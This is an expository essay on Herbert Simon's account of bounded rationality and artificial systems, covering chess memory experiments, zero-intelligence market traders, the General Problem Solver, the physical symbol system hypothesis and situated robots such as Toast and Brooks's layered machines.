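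Practice can change performance much more than these revisions suggest. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported on a student who practised repeating digits for more than 230 hours. The number he could repeat, heard at one digit per second, rose from seven to 79. He was a keen runner, and he remembered groups of digits as running times. But when the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. So he had learned a method for digits, and his short-term memory was apparently no larger than before.

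### Masters and random boards

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others showed chess players a position from a real game for about five seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it. Masters could replace twenty or more pieces with hardly a mistake, while beginners got very few right. But when the pieces were placed at random, the masters did only slightly better than the beginners. Simon concludes that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as one chunk, rather than having a special gift for visual memory. A master who recognizes the Grünfeld Defence, a standard opening, immediately knows where about a dozen pieces stand.

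Readers can try a similar test by memorizing this square:

    4  9  2
    3  5  7
    8  1  6

After looking away from a square of numbers, most people can quickly say which number is to the right of 3. Simon expects them to take much longer to say which number is diagonally above and to the right of 3. If memory held something like a photograph, the two questions should be about equally easy, so he infers that we store the square as three short lists.

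In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled earlier chess experiments and found that stronger players also remember random positions slightly but reliably better. Most of the individual experiments had tested too few players to detect the difference. The finding weakens the original contrast but fits Simon's explanation, because even a random board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a master knows more groups.

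### What the entrepreneur has to know

Economists had long relied on something like the hypothesis about the ant. In the textbook theory of the firm, an entrepreneur knows what every level of output would cost and earn, and chooses the most profitable one. Suppose she can sell q units at a price of 100 − q, and each unit costs her 20. Her profit is 80q − q², which is greatest when she makes 40 units and charges 60. If the government taxes each unit by 10, she will make 35 units and charge 65. We can predict both choices without knowing how she calculates them.

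Simon says that such predictions need only "substantive" rationality, which is how well an action suits the goal and the surroundings. "Procedural" rationality is the ability to discover a suitable action using the knowledge and computing power available. It matters once the entrepreneur has to guess how many units she could sell at each price, or which products to design. If she wrongly thinks she can charge 120 − q, she will plan to make 50 units if there is no tax, and we can predict that only if we know her beliefs as well as the facts.

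Some economists reply that competition makes procedures irrelevant, because firms that don't maximize profits will fail, however they make decisions. Simon answers that competition favours the best of the firms that exist, which may be far from the best possible firm. He compares this to walking uphill in California until the ground stops rising, which is more likely to lead to a small hill than to Mount Whitney. Similarly, a society that had never measured anything would probably choose the metric system over English units, but one that already uses English units may never find it worth the cost of switching.

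### Traders without a strategy

An experiment with computer traders tests more directly how much the surroundings can do. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. Ladley (2012) describes the set-up in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, some buyers and some sellers. Each buyer had a set value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a set cost. Any trader could name a price at any time, and a trade took place when a buyer's bid met a seller's offer.

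Graduate business students traded in some of these markets, and programs traded in others. The programs picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200 and neither learned nor remembered anything. Some programs could name any price, while others had a budget rule that prevented them from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest gains possible. Ladley reports that both the students and the programs with the budget rule came close to 99 percent. Programs without the rule reached about 90 percent or less.

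A small example shows how random trading can work so well. Suppose two buyers value a good at 100 and 70, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 50 and 150. The third seller never sells, because his cost is more than either buyer would pay. The largest possible gain is therefore the buyers' total value minus the other two sellers' total cost, 170 − 80 = 90. The total is the same whichever of these two sellers each buyer deals with, because the price only moves money between buyer and seller. If the traders never accept a loss and keep bidding until no more trades are possible, they will achieve 100 percent of the possible gain.

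But if the third seller's cost is 80, he may sell to the first buyer. If the cheapest seller then supplies the other buyer, the total gain is 170 − 110 = 60, two-thirds of the maximum. Efficiency therefore depends partly on the costs and values of people who would not trade in an ideal market. In later work, which Ladley reviews, Gode and Sunder found that the size of this loss depends on the shape of supply and demand among such people, as well as on the rules of the auction.

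Prices depend more than efficiency does on how traders behave. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each want one unit that they value at 100. Competition between the sellers should bring the price down to 50. Random traders will trade anywhere between 50 and 100, although they still achieve the full gain of 250. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical price, by an amount that probability theory can predict. They concluded that random traders had appeared to find the right price only because of the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. When Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a very simple ability to learn, prices came much closer to those in human markets.

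The original programs also had plenty of chances to draw new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient. The ability to learn then raises efficiency sharply, whereas in the original set-up it lowers efficiency slightly. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) draws a more limited conclusion than the 1993 experiment might suggest, saying that some important market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence while others depend on it.

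Simon used the 1993 experiment to support Friedrich Hayek's view that markets work because each participant needs to know so little. He argued that markets can balance supply and demand without anyone optimizing, but denied that they reach the best possible outcome. The experiment partly counts against that denial, since random traders got very close to the best outcome in these markets. But the markets had only one good, and each trader knew exactly what it was worth to him. An entrepreneur who has to guess next year's sales has a much harder problem.

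### Inside or outside?

The budget rule accounts for the difference between about 90 and 99 percent, so it matters whether the rule belongs to the market or to the traders. Gode and Sunder credit it to the structure of the market, which is fair for their programs. But a seller at an ordinary street market is free to accept less than he paid, and refuses because he knows his costs. Ladley describes the same condition as traders having the judgement and opportunity to turn down bad trades. If we count that judgement as part of the trader, much of the result comes from inside him.

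Simon does not always draw the boundary between the inner and outer environments in the same place. In his first chapter, the goal is a separate term that links the two environments. In the second, the goal of maximizing profit "fully defines" the firm's inner environment. In the third, people's goals define the interface. For the firm, he draws the boundary at the entrepreneur's skin, which puts her factory outside and her brain inside. But he also counts the computers that assist her brain as inside, although they are not under her skin.

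How much behaviour we attribute to the surroundings depends on where we draw the boundary between the inner and outer environments. If the entrepreneur's factory can produce only 30 units, she makes 30 instead of 40. She has adapted perfectly to her surroundings if the boundary is her skin, but if it is the factory fence, the same output reflects a limit of the inner environment. Goals also affect behaviour. Two ants on the same beach will take different paths if one is going home and the other is looking for food, so Simon's hypothesis makes sense only if we hold the goal fixed or count it separately.

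Memory is the most important case. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns. If those patterns are part of the master's surroundings, a master and a beginner at the same board are in different surroundings, and the difference between their moves is not evidence against the hypothesis that human beings are simple. The hypothesis is therefore partly true by definition.

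Simon's reason for treating memory this way appears in the abstract of his 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, which describes the problem solver as a "serial machine" with access to two very large stores, long-term memory and external memory. Looking for a date in one's memory is quite like looking for it in an almanac, but a chess master's knowledge, unlike an almanac, changes how the board looks to him. He recognizes a castled king at a glance, without searching, so his knowledge seems more like part of him than like a reference book he consults.

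To the charge that his claim is true by definition, Simon in effect replies that the important line is between what we learn and what is built into us. He warns psychologists not to confuse the two. Everything we learn is artificial in his sense, because people can replace it with something better. He claims that only a few built-in limits remain, and that they are the same across many tasks. That claim could have turned out false. Chess masters might have remembered random boards perfectly, or the student who learned to repeat 79 digits might have been equally good with letters.

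Many linguists have challenged this part of the claim, arguing that children could never learn to speak without built-in machinery for language. If they are right, the inner environment is more complicated than Simon says. Simon accepts that all languages share some very general features, such as phrases within phrases. But he thinks these may come from features of the nervous system that we also use for other kinds of thinking, since memory too seems to consist of lists within lists.

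Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, reads Simon as interested in the inner architecture because it limits adaptation and stays the same across many different environments. This is a useful way to separate inner from outer, but where the boundary falls depends on how long one watches. A chess master's 50,000 patterns hardly change during a single game, so someone studying his next move can treat them as inner limits, just like the size of his short-term memory. That doesn't work for studying how he became a master, because he acquired the patterns over many years.

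### The cost of thinking

The American psychologist John Anderson took the study of surroundings further in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). In his method, rational analysis, the researcher specifies the goal of a mental ability and describes the environment to which it has adapted. The researcher then works out the best behaviour, assuming as little as possible about the mind's limits, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

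Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting in 1991. They looked at words in newspaper headlines, words that adults said to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. The longer it had been since a word or sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and this decline resembled the curve of human forgetting. Forgetting may therefore be a sensible way to keep the things we are most likely to need. Arctic animals' white fur is explained in the same way, but Anderson and Schooler had the advantage of measuring the environment separately from the behaviour. Unlike Simon, Anderson treats memory as something that has adapted to the environment rather than as part of it.

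In a footnote to the book, Simon connects his own 1991 comment on rational analysis with his older argument about the limits of rationality in organizations. A newer approach puts those limits into the calculation. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). In simplified form, their formula is to

choose h from H to maximize E[u(h, e) − cost(h)].

Here h is a mental procedure, H is the set of procedures the person's brain can carry out, and e is the state of the surroundings. u is the value of the result, the cost is the time and effort of thinking, and E is the average over the situations the person is likely to meet. This problem resembles the diet problem, but the person chooses between ways of thinking instead of foods.

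A hasty choice can be the best use of a limited mind when little is at stake. Suppose someone has to choose between two options, and each time she imagines how they might turn out, she has a 70 percent chance of favouring the better one. If she does this three times and goes with the majority, she will be right about 78 percent of the time, but she loses half a point for each attempt. If the right choice is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, thinking once gives her 6.5 points on average and thinking three times gives her about 6.3. If the right choice is worth 100 points, thinking three times gives her about 77 points on average, compared with 69.5 for thinking once.

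In this formula, u is the goal, e is the outer environment, and H and the cost represent the inner environment. Simon would probably have objected that finding the best procedure can be harder than solving the original problem, as he did when Stigler proposed that people search until further searching is no longer worthwhile. Defenders can reply that only the researcher has to do the calculation, because evolution and learning may have brought people close to the answer without it. That is plausible for things we do often, such as remembering names, but less so for a decision we make once.

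The theory also risks explaining too much, because almost any behaviour can come out as optimal if researchers choose the penalty for mental effort after seeing what people did. They can avoid this by estimating the penalty in one task and using it to predict behaviour in another, much as Simon used memory limits found in experiments on memorizing syllables to explain how people remember chessboards.

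## The General Problem Solver: a program that pursues goals

If human thinking is as simple as Simon supposed, a fairly short program should be able to reproduce some of it. Simon began testing this idea in the 1950s with the computer scientist Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic using methods they had found largely by examining their own thinking. In 1957 they moved on to the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and tried to write a program that went through the same steps.

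The program's basic method is means-ends analysis. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) illustrates it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to telephone. At each step, the parent finds a difference, picks something known to reduce that kind of difference, and then deals with whatever prevents its use.

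### From one formula to another

GPS works on problems described in terms of objects and operators. An operator changes one object into another, as a saw changes logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them. GPS represents the present and desired states as objects in the same notation, so it can compare them feature by feature.

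The General Problem Solver (GPS) has three main types of goal, and each leads to others. To transform one object into another, GPS finds the most important difference between them and sets the goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it looks in a "table of connections" for an operator that affects differences of that kind, and sets the goal of applying it. To apply an operator that doesn't fit the object, it sets the goal of transforming the object into one that does fit. After applying an operator, GPS compares the result with the desired object and starts again.

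One small problem is to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where each letter stands for some statement:

1. GPS compares the two formulas. Both contain the same letters and join two parts with "and", but R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. This is a difference in position.
2. The table links position to a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". GPS applies the rule and gets "(if not P then Q) and R".
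3. It compares again. The left-hand part should have an "or" but has an "if", which is a difference in connective.
4. The first rule it finds for changing connectives turns "A or B" into "not (not A and not B)". To use this rule, GPS would first have to change the "if" into an "or". That is no easier than the problem it already has, so it rejects the subgoal.
5. The next rule turns "if A then B" into "not A or B". Here A is "not P", and the two "nots" cancel, so the result is "(P or Q) and R".
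6. P and Q are now the wrong way round. GPS uses the swapping rule on them, compares once more, finds no difference and stops.

GPS dealt with R's position first because it ranks any difference between whole formulas above differences between their parts. The ranking also explains step 4. GPS rejects a subgoal that is no easier than the one it came from, and since the list of differences is finite, a chain of ever easier subgoals must end.

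GPS has a goal in much the same sense as the torpedo that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, because the remaining difference between its current state and its goal determines its next step. But the torpedo steers by signals from a real ship, while GPS compares two descriptions that people have typed in.

### What the designers supplied

The program was general because its methods did not depend on the subject. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a later version whose core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained no facts about any particular subject. The part for logic took up about 2,100 more, and the part for "missionaries and cannibals", a puzzle about crossing a river in a small boat, about 900. Newell, Shaw and Simon also worked through a trigonometric proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1, which required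 33 goals and subgoals.

However, people had to give GPS information about each subject. In logic, they gave it a notation for formulas and twelve rules for changing them. Together these define the problem space, the set of all situations the program can consider. They also gave it six kinds of difference to look for, such as a missing letter or a different connective, along with the table of connections and the ranking of differences.

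The table was the easiest of these to automate. A program can discover that the swapping rule affects position by comparing the rule's two sides, and Newell, Shaw and Simon thought such a program would not be difficult to write. But somebody still had to realize that connectives were worth comparing and that formula length, for example, was not. The ranking also contains knowledge of logic. A missing letter ranks highest and position lowest, presumably because the parts of a formula are usually easy to swap at the end.

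### When one step undoes another

In the logic problem, moving R to the right didn't affect the connective on the left, so GPS could deal with the two differences separately. In chapter 5 of his book, Simon warns that this method is reliable only where the effects of actions are roughly independent. Real actions often have side effects that create new differences, and some actions are possible only after other differences have been removed. So a series of steps that achieves some of the goals may not be the start of any good solution.

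An example in "The Architecture of Complexity" shows how much easier a problem is when its parts can be solved independently. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. The clicks would help little if turning one dial moved the others.

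Three toy blocks are enough to cause trouble. Suppose a program can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Block C starts on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who studied it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1970s. A program that finishes one subgoal before starting on the other will have to undo the first, whichever one it chooses:

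| Order of work | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Finish "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Finish "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Work on both together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

If the program achieves "A on B" first, B can't move because A is on top of it. If it achieves "B on C" first, A is at the bottom of a pile of three. The table is for a program that checks both subgoals again at the end and repairs any damage. A program that crosses off each subgoal as it achieves it will stop too early, with one subgoal unmet, and one that never undoes a finished subgoal will get stuck.

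A person can help the program by adding a third subgoal, that C should be on the table, and ranking the three from the bottom of the tower upwards. The program then finds the three-move solution without conflict, because a block already in place at the bottom never has to move again. But the program did not discover this fact about towers, so the person had to understand it in order to rank the subgoals.

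Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so they also gave GPS a planning method. The method leaves out some details, solves the simplified problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the real one. In logic, for example, it ignores the connectives and the order of the letters. This can save a great deal of work. With five choices at each step, a twelve-step problem has about 244 million possible sequences, while three four-step problems have only 1,875 in total.

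A plan may fail once the program puts the details back, as the first plan did in their example. With the blocks, a natural detail to leave out would be the rule that a block can move only when nothing is on top of it. The simplified plan would then have two moves, A onto B and B onto C, and the program would run into the same trouble as before in either order.

### Learning from one's own assumptions

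Someone who tells a program to finish one subgoal at a time may not realize that it will sometimes undo its own work. Similarly, Simon argues in the first chapter of his book that a simulation can teach us something new because we can't foresee everything our assumptions imply, even when they are correct. Meteorologists, for example, may know the laws that govern the air and still need a computer to work out tomorrow's weather. Simon holds this view while accepting two common sayings, that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it and that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do.

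A simulation can also show that an assumption is wrong, if its results are as strange as George Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes a day. Writing the program can be useful even before anyone runs it. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, quote Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, who argued in 1963 that a simulation will not run if its author has left out a necessary mechanism, whereas someone writing a theory in words can easily overlook one. His argument is a little optimistic, since a programmer can fill the gap with an arbitrary guess and the program will still run.

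Simon also thought that simulation could help when we know little about a system's inner workings. We usually want to explain only a few features of its behaviour, and these depend on the level below only in a rough, simplified way. Otherwise, he points out, the safety of bridges might depend on the latest theory of elementary particles. Similarly, a program might explain how people solve logic problems without representing neurons.

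But two programs can reach the same answer by different routes, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a program thinks as people do. The students' spoken comments allowed the researchers to compare the program's steps with the students' own. Those comments had also suggested many of the program's mechanisms, so a match with the same students would prove little. The better test is whether GPS matches people whose comments its designers had never heard.

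### Building it to find out

Simon concluded that the study of computers is partly an experimental science, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a complicated program. His example is time-sharing, in which one computer serves many people at once by switching rapidly between them. Designers in the 1960s had only fragments of theory to work from. Most of their systems had serious faults at first, and most of their predictions about performance were badly wrong. They made progress by building the systems, watching how they behaved with real users, and improving them.

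Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), extend this to programs in general and call each new one an experiment. They add that researchers have an advantage over many other scientists because they can inspect a program and relate its structure to its behaviour. If a theorem-proving program has too many possibilities to search, a few runs and a look at the code should show why, without building a hundred copies for a statistical test. This works well for finding a flaw, but a few successful runs are weaker evidence of a program's general ability, particularly if its designers chose the problems.

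In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) argues that such programs are theories as well as experiments. The Logic Theorist embodied a theory of what a system needs to solve problems, and GPS embodied the theory that people commonly use means-ends analysis. He thinks two programs written from the same verbal description are different theories, because they may behave differently. The blocks example supports this view, since "achieve the subgoals one at a time" describes both the program that repairs the tower and the one that stops too soon.

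Simon also separates three aims that artificial intelligence researchers may have: to understand intelligence in general, to explain human thinking, or to build something that does useful work. A program can succeed at one and fail at another. GPS was meant mainly to explain human thinking, so being slower than a specialized logic program does not count against it as a theory of how students think.

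### Symbols

Newell and Simon wrote their 1976 paper as the lecture for their Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. It presents a hypothesis about what they call physical symbol systems, which is much broader than their hypothesis about means-ends analysis. A physical symbol system combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or respond to it. An expression can also stand for a process that the system can carry out. People and computers are the most important examples of such systems.

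Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to be generally intelligent. By general intelligence they mean the range of intelligence that people show, including the ability to act suitably for one's goals and surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

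Newell and Simon acknowledged that they couldn't prove this by logic and had to rely on evidence. For sufficiency, they cited twenty years of programs that played games, proved theorems, solved scheduling problems and interpreted pictures. For necessity, they cited psychologists' success in modelling human problem solving and memory with symbols. They also argued that it had no serious competitor, since older psychological theories were too vague for anyone to show that they could produce intelligent behaviour.

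The evidence was much narrower than the hypothesis. Researchers had started with easy, well-structured tasks, and Newell and Simon admitted that few programs performed at an expert level. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remains valuable even though many diseases have other causes. But the comparison doesn't suit the claim that intelligence requires symbols, because a single intelligent system without them would refute that claim.

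Newell and Simon also proposed that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means trying possible solutions in an order that makes success likely. They thought that knowledge should keep the search small. Chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, and Newell and Simon considered it an important empirical finding that searching huge numbers of positions was an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining up to about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue was still a symbol system that searched, so its victory counts against their claim about chess but not against the hypothesis itself.

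### Who chooses the problem space?

A common objection to programs like GPS is that people did the hard part before the program started, by deciding how to represent the problem. Newell and Simon gave a good example themselves. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. A program that represents only squares and dominoes may have to try an enormous number of arrangements. Almost all the difficulty is in noticing that colour matters. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

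Newell and Simon called the discovery of good representations "largely unexplored territory". They suggested that it might be another kind of search, through possible representations instead of possible solutions. But somebody would then have to supply the space of representations, which seems only to postpone the difficulty. This doesn't necessarily rule out the idea, since people also start with abilities they didn't choose, but nobody had described a space broad enough to contain the useful representations and small enough to search.

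Simon and the psychologist John R. Hayes did automate part of the work with a program called UNDERSTAND, which Simon describes in the fourth chapter of his book. It read a puzzle's instructions in English and built a representation that a program like GPS could use. But such instructions normally list the objects and the legal moves, and someone explaining the domino puzzle has no reason to mention colour. The objection is even stronger for ill-structured problems such as designing a house.

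Trained neural networks have changed this argument because they develop many of their own representations. Training a network adjusts the strengths of the numerical connections between its many simple units. In 1976 Newell and Simon said that programs were nowhere near human ability at recognizing scenes or understanding speech. Networks now do both well, and can also converse and write software, without a programmer listing the differences that matter. Holme and Tsvetkova say that Simon's kind of artificial intelligence may seem "a bit outdated", but they credit it with great influence, mostly through expert systems. These programs applied specialists' knowledge and were perhaps the first commercially successful kind of artificial intelligence.

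Newell and Simon can no longer rely on the absence of a competitor, but their claim of sufficiency still stands. Networks usually run on general-purpose computers, which closely resemble what they define as physical symbol systems. If a network on such a computer is generally intelligent, then somebody has organized a symbol system to be generally intelligent, although not in the way Newell and Simon expected.

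The claim of necessity is harder to defend. It would be almost empty if it were satisfied merely because a network runs on a computer, which is a symbol system. Newell and Simon insisted that they were making a specific claim about how intelligent systems are organized, and not merely that a universal computer could imitate them. Their definition requires expressions that last until something changes them, and symbols that can stand for any expression. The patterns of activity inside a network do not obviously meet these conditions. A language model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back comes closer, since the written words are lasting expressions that affect what it does next. The claim therefore depends on whether researchers find similar structures inside networks, or on whether we count the text as part of the system.

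## Robots designed around the regularities of their surroundings

GPS worked on formulas that changed only when the program changed them. A kitchen can change without the cook doing anything, as when milk boils over or someone else moves the spoons, but it also has features that make the work easier, which a formula doesn't. A cook doesn't have to remember whether she has broken the eggs, because she can look in the bowl. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill propose designing robots and programs to take advantage of such features.

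Agre and Horswill begin by contrasting Simon's early work with his later work. In *Administrative Behavior*, people manage with limited minds because an organization gives them orderly surroundings. The division of labour saves them from mastering every task, and fixed procedures save them from inventing their own. The theory treats person and surroundings as separate and explains how the surroundings make up for the person's weaknesses. Agre and Horswill argue that this distinction blurred in Newell and Simon's later work on problem solving. There, the environment became the series of choices that a problem presents, and it was often unclear whether a search took place in the mind or in the world.

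This hardly matters in chess, because a player who imagines a legal move knows exactly what it will do to the board. It matters in a kitchen, where a real egg may not break as cleanly as an imagined one. Simon came to accept part of this criticism. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, admit that early artificial intelligence paid little attention to the difference between internal and external representations. For example, in a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the discs could be read as either a mental picture or the real thing.

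### Cats, kitchens and tongue depressors

Agre and Horswill use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary activities in it. A cat and its owner share a physical kitchen, but the space under a chair means something different to each of them.

Hospital staff cannot see whether an instrument is sterile, and it would be hopeless to let germs spread and treat each infection as it became severe. So they customarily wash their hands, sterilize instruments after use and keep operating rooms cleaner than hallways, whether or not a particular patient needs it. These customs let a nurse tell whether a tongue depressor is clean by where it is, because clean ones are kept in paper wrappers and used ones are thrown in the bin.

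Agre and Horswill first describe such regularities and then look for the simplest mechanism that can do the job in those surroundings. With GPS, the general method came first, and people then had to describe each subject in a form that suited that method.

Many regularities keep tasks from interfering with each other. People do different jobs in different places, at different times and with different materials. Someone who always keeps a torch in the car doesn't need to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every drive. Agre and Horswill connect this with Simon's near-decomposability and with Sussman's work on stacking blocks. Planning researchers had studied what to do when subgoals interfere, but Agre and Horswill ask why interference is so often absent.

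### A short-order cook

Their program Toast works in a simulated restaurant kitchen. In one run it had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and clean up. It started the toast while butter melted for the omelette, and laid out cutlery while the bread was toasting. This looks like careful scheduling, but Toast never makes a schedule. At each tick of the simulation's clock, it follows the same short routine:

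1. Pick a food that is already being cooked.
2. Look up the action that will bring it to its next state.
3. If the action requires tools, pick some of the right kind. If they are ready, perform the action.
4. If a tool isn't ready, do whatever helps to make it ready, such as washing it.

Toast stores no plan and no model of the kitchen. It finds everything it needs in the kitchen itself, so it can continue after some kinds of interference without revising anything.

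This works because two conditions hold. First, in each state of a food, or "material", only one action moves it to the next state. An egg, for example, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked. Second, a tool can be returned to its ready state without affecting anything else, and every other action that involves the tool requires it to be ready. A whisk meets this condition because washing it does nothing to the eggs.

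### From one egg to a whole breakfast

Agre and Horswill prove that these conditions are enough by reducing a complicated kitchen to a simple one. They treat an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Let π be a way of discarding detail, for example by ignoring everything except one egg and one pan. The reduction is valid if every action a in the simple kitchen has a matching action a′ in the full one, such that

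π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′)) for every state s′ of the full kitchen.

Acting and then discarding the detail gives the same result as discarding the detail and then acting. So a policy that solves the simple problem will also solve the full one, once we translate its actions back.

The simplest kitchen has one egg and no tools. Each state has only one useful action, so the policy is to take that action until the egg is cooked. This policy can fail only if the egg starts out cooked past the goal, because cooking can't be reversed. Adding tools changes little, since the cook can clean a dirty whisk without changing the egg.

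With several eggs, the cook also needs a rule for choosing which one to work on. Taking the leftmost unfinished egg works because the choice changes only when that egg is finished. A cook who picked unfinished eggs in no fixed order might keep starting new ones and never finish any.

Finally, the cook can switch between two dishes if the policy for each dish would succeed alone, the two policies affect different objects, and both keep getting turns. Each dish then goes through the same states as it would alone, with pauses. Toast's table therefore needs only one entry for each state of a single egg, even though ten eggs with five possible states each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations of states. The toy blocks that caused trouble for means-ends analysis don't meet these conditions, because "A on B" and "B on C" both involve block B.

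The proof also assumes that the cook can always wait without changing anything, which Agre and Horswill say is not a trivial assumption. A pancake on a hot burner will burn while the cook waits. The rule about turns guarantees only that each dish gets attention eventually, which may be too late for the pancake. Another difficulty is that one dish may occupy a burner or bowl for a long time. If two dishes need two burners each and the stove has only two, each dish may end up with one burner, and the cook can finish neither. Agre and Horswill observe that people usually avoid this by owning enough equipment.

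Toast also has to distinguish the eggs it is cooking from the others. In the first version, an egg was in use if it was no longer whole. In a later one, eggs in use were on the counter or in the pan, and the others were in the refrigerator. Either convention means the program doesn't have to store a record of which eggs are in use, but it works only if everyone follows it. For example, the later version would presumably cook an egg that a customer left on the counter.

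Agre and Horswill built both the cook and the kitchen, so Toast's success shows that the conditions are sufficient but not how often real kitchens meet them. They also concede that people don't always use things in customary ways. When someone pries open a lid with a spoon, for example, the spoon's physical properties "show through", the phrase Simon used for a system pushed to its limits.

### Robots without a map

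Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already built robots that worked in real offices by relying on their surroundings. Vera and Simon explain that the robots were controlled in layers and that no part of a robot had a map of the whole office. In the lowest layer, sonar measured the distance and direction of nearby objects every second. One part of this layer stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated objects as if they pushed the robot away, added up the pushes and turned the robot if the total was large enough. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it explore. Higher layers could override lower ones, except when a lower layer was busy with something like avoiding an obstacle.

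Vera and Simon compare these robots to Simon's ant, which can get home without a map. They doubt the approach extends much further. A chimpanzee that has seen where someone hid food takes the most direct way back to it, even if it first went there by a roundabout route, so it must remember something like a layout.

They also report that Chuck Thorpe and his colleagues had built similar indoor robots, which "failed badly" outdoors. The robots had depended on regularities of buildings, and their designers apparently discovered how much only when they took the robots outside. The team had to rethink the whole task for Navlab, a driverless vehicle. One version used a neural network to follow the road, but the network couldn't select a left turn to reach a destination, so a separate system with a map took over at such points.

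### Are these robots using symbols?

Brooks's robots and Pengi, a program by Agre and David Chapman that played a video game, became the main examples of "situated action", a loose family of views that played down plans and internal models. Some of its supporters denied that intelligence depends on symbols. Vera and Simon reply that both systems are full of symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, which are patterns that a system can use to access the things they stand for. A sonar reading that leads to a turn is such a symbol, and so is Pengi's label for "the bee that is chasing me", even though it may refer to a different bee a moment later.

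They support this with two programs for the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a pile of discs on one peg, and the solver has to move them all to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The first program works from a list of goals in its memory. It can solve the puzzle without looking, but it will go wrong if somebody moves a disc. The second keeps no list. It looks for the largest disc that isn't yet on the final peg and moves it there if it can. If another disc is in the way, it tries to move the largest such disc to the remaining peg, and so on until some move is possible. After each move, it looks again. It solves the three-disc puzzle in seven moves, the minimum, and can recover if somebody moves a disc. Both programs are symbol systems, so a designer can use symbols without elaborate planning.

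Relying on the surroundings works only when the important information is visible. Vera and Simon cite Jill Larkin's study of people making coffee, in which 70 of 100 errors happened because people couldn't see something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

Their argument succeeds against anyone who says that these robots have no internal states that stand for things, but partly because they define "symbol" so broadly. They count DNA as symbolic, and see every reason to count nerve impulses too. Clancey (1993), in *Situated action*, replies that "symbol" can usefully cover words, smoke signals and maps in the brain, but that a science of symbols has to distinguish between them. This seems right, because if a sonar reading and a sentence are both symbols, a designer learns very little about how to build a robot from knowing that it uses symbols.

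The two sides disagree less about when simple robots will work. Vera and Simon write that a situated system survives if its environment is "sufficiently subdivided into semi-independent components" and empty enough that the system can safely ignore the rest. Agre and Horswill's conditions on tools and materials are a precise version of much the same idea. The two sides differ over how common such environments are, though neither counted them. Agre and Horswill think that activities with many interacting parts are rare, while Vera and Simon give examples such as canoeists who plan a route through rapids and return to it after dodging a rock.

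### A hundred homes

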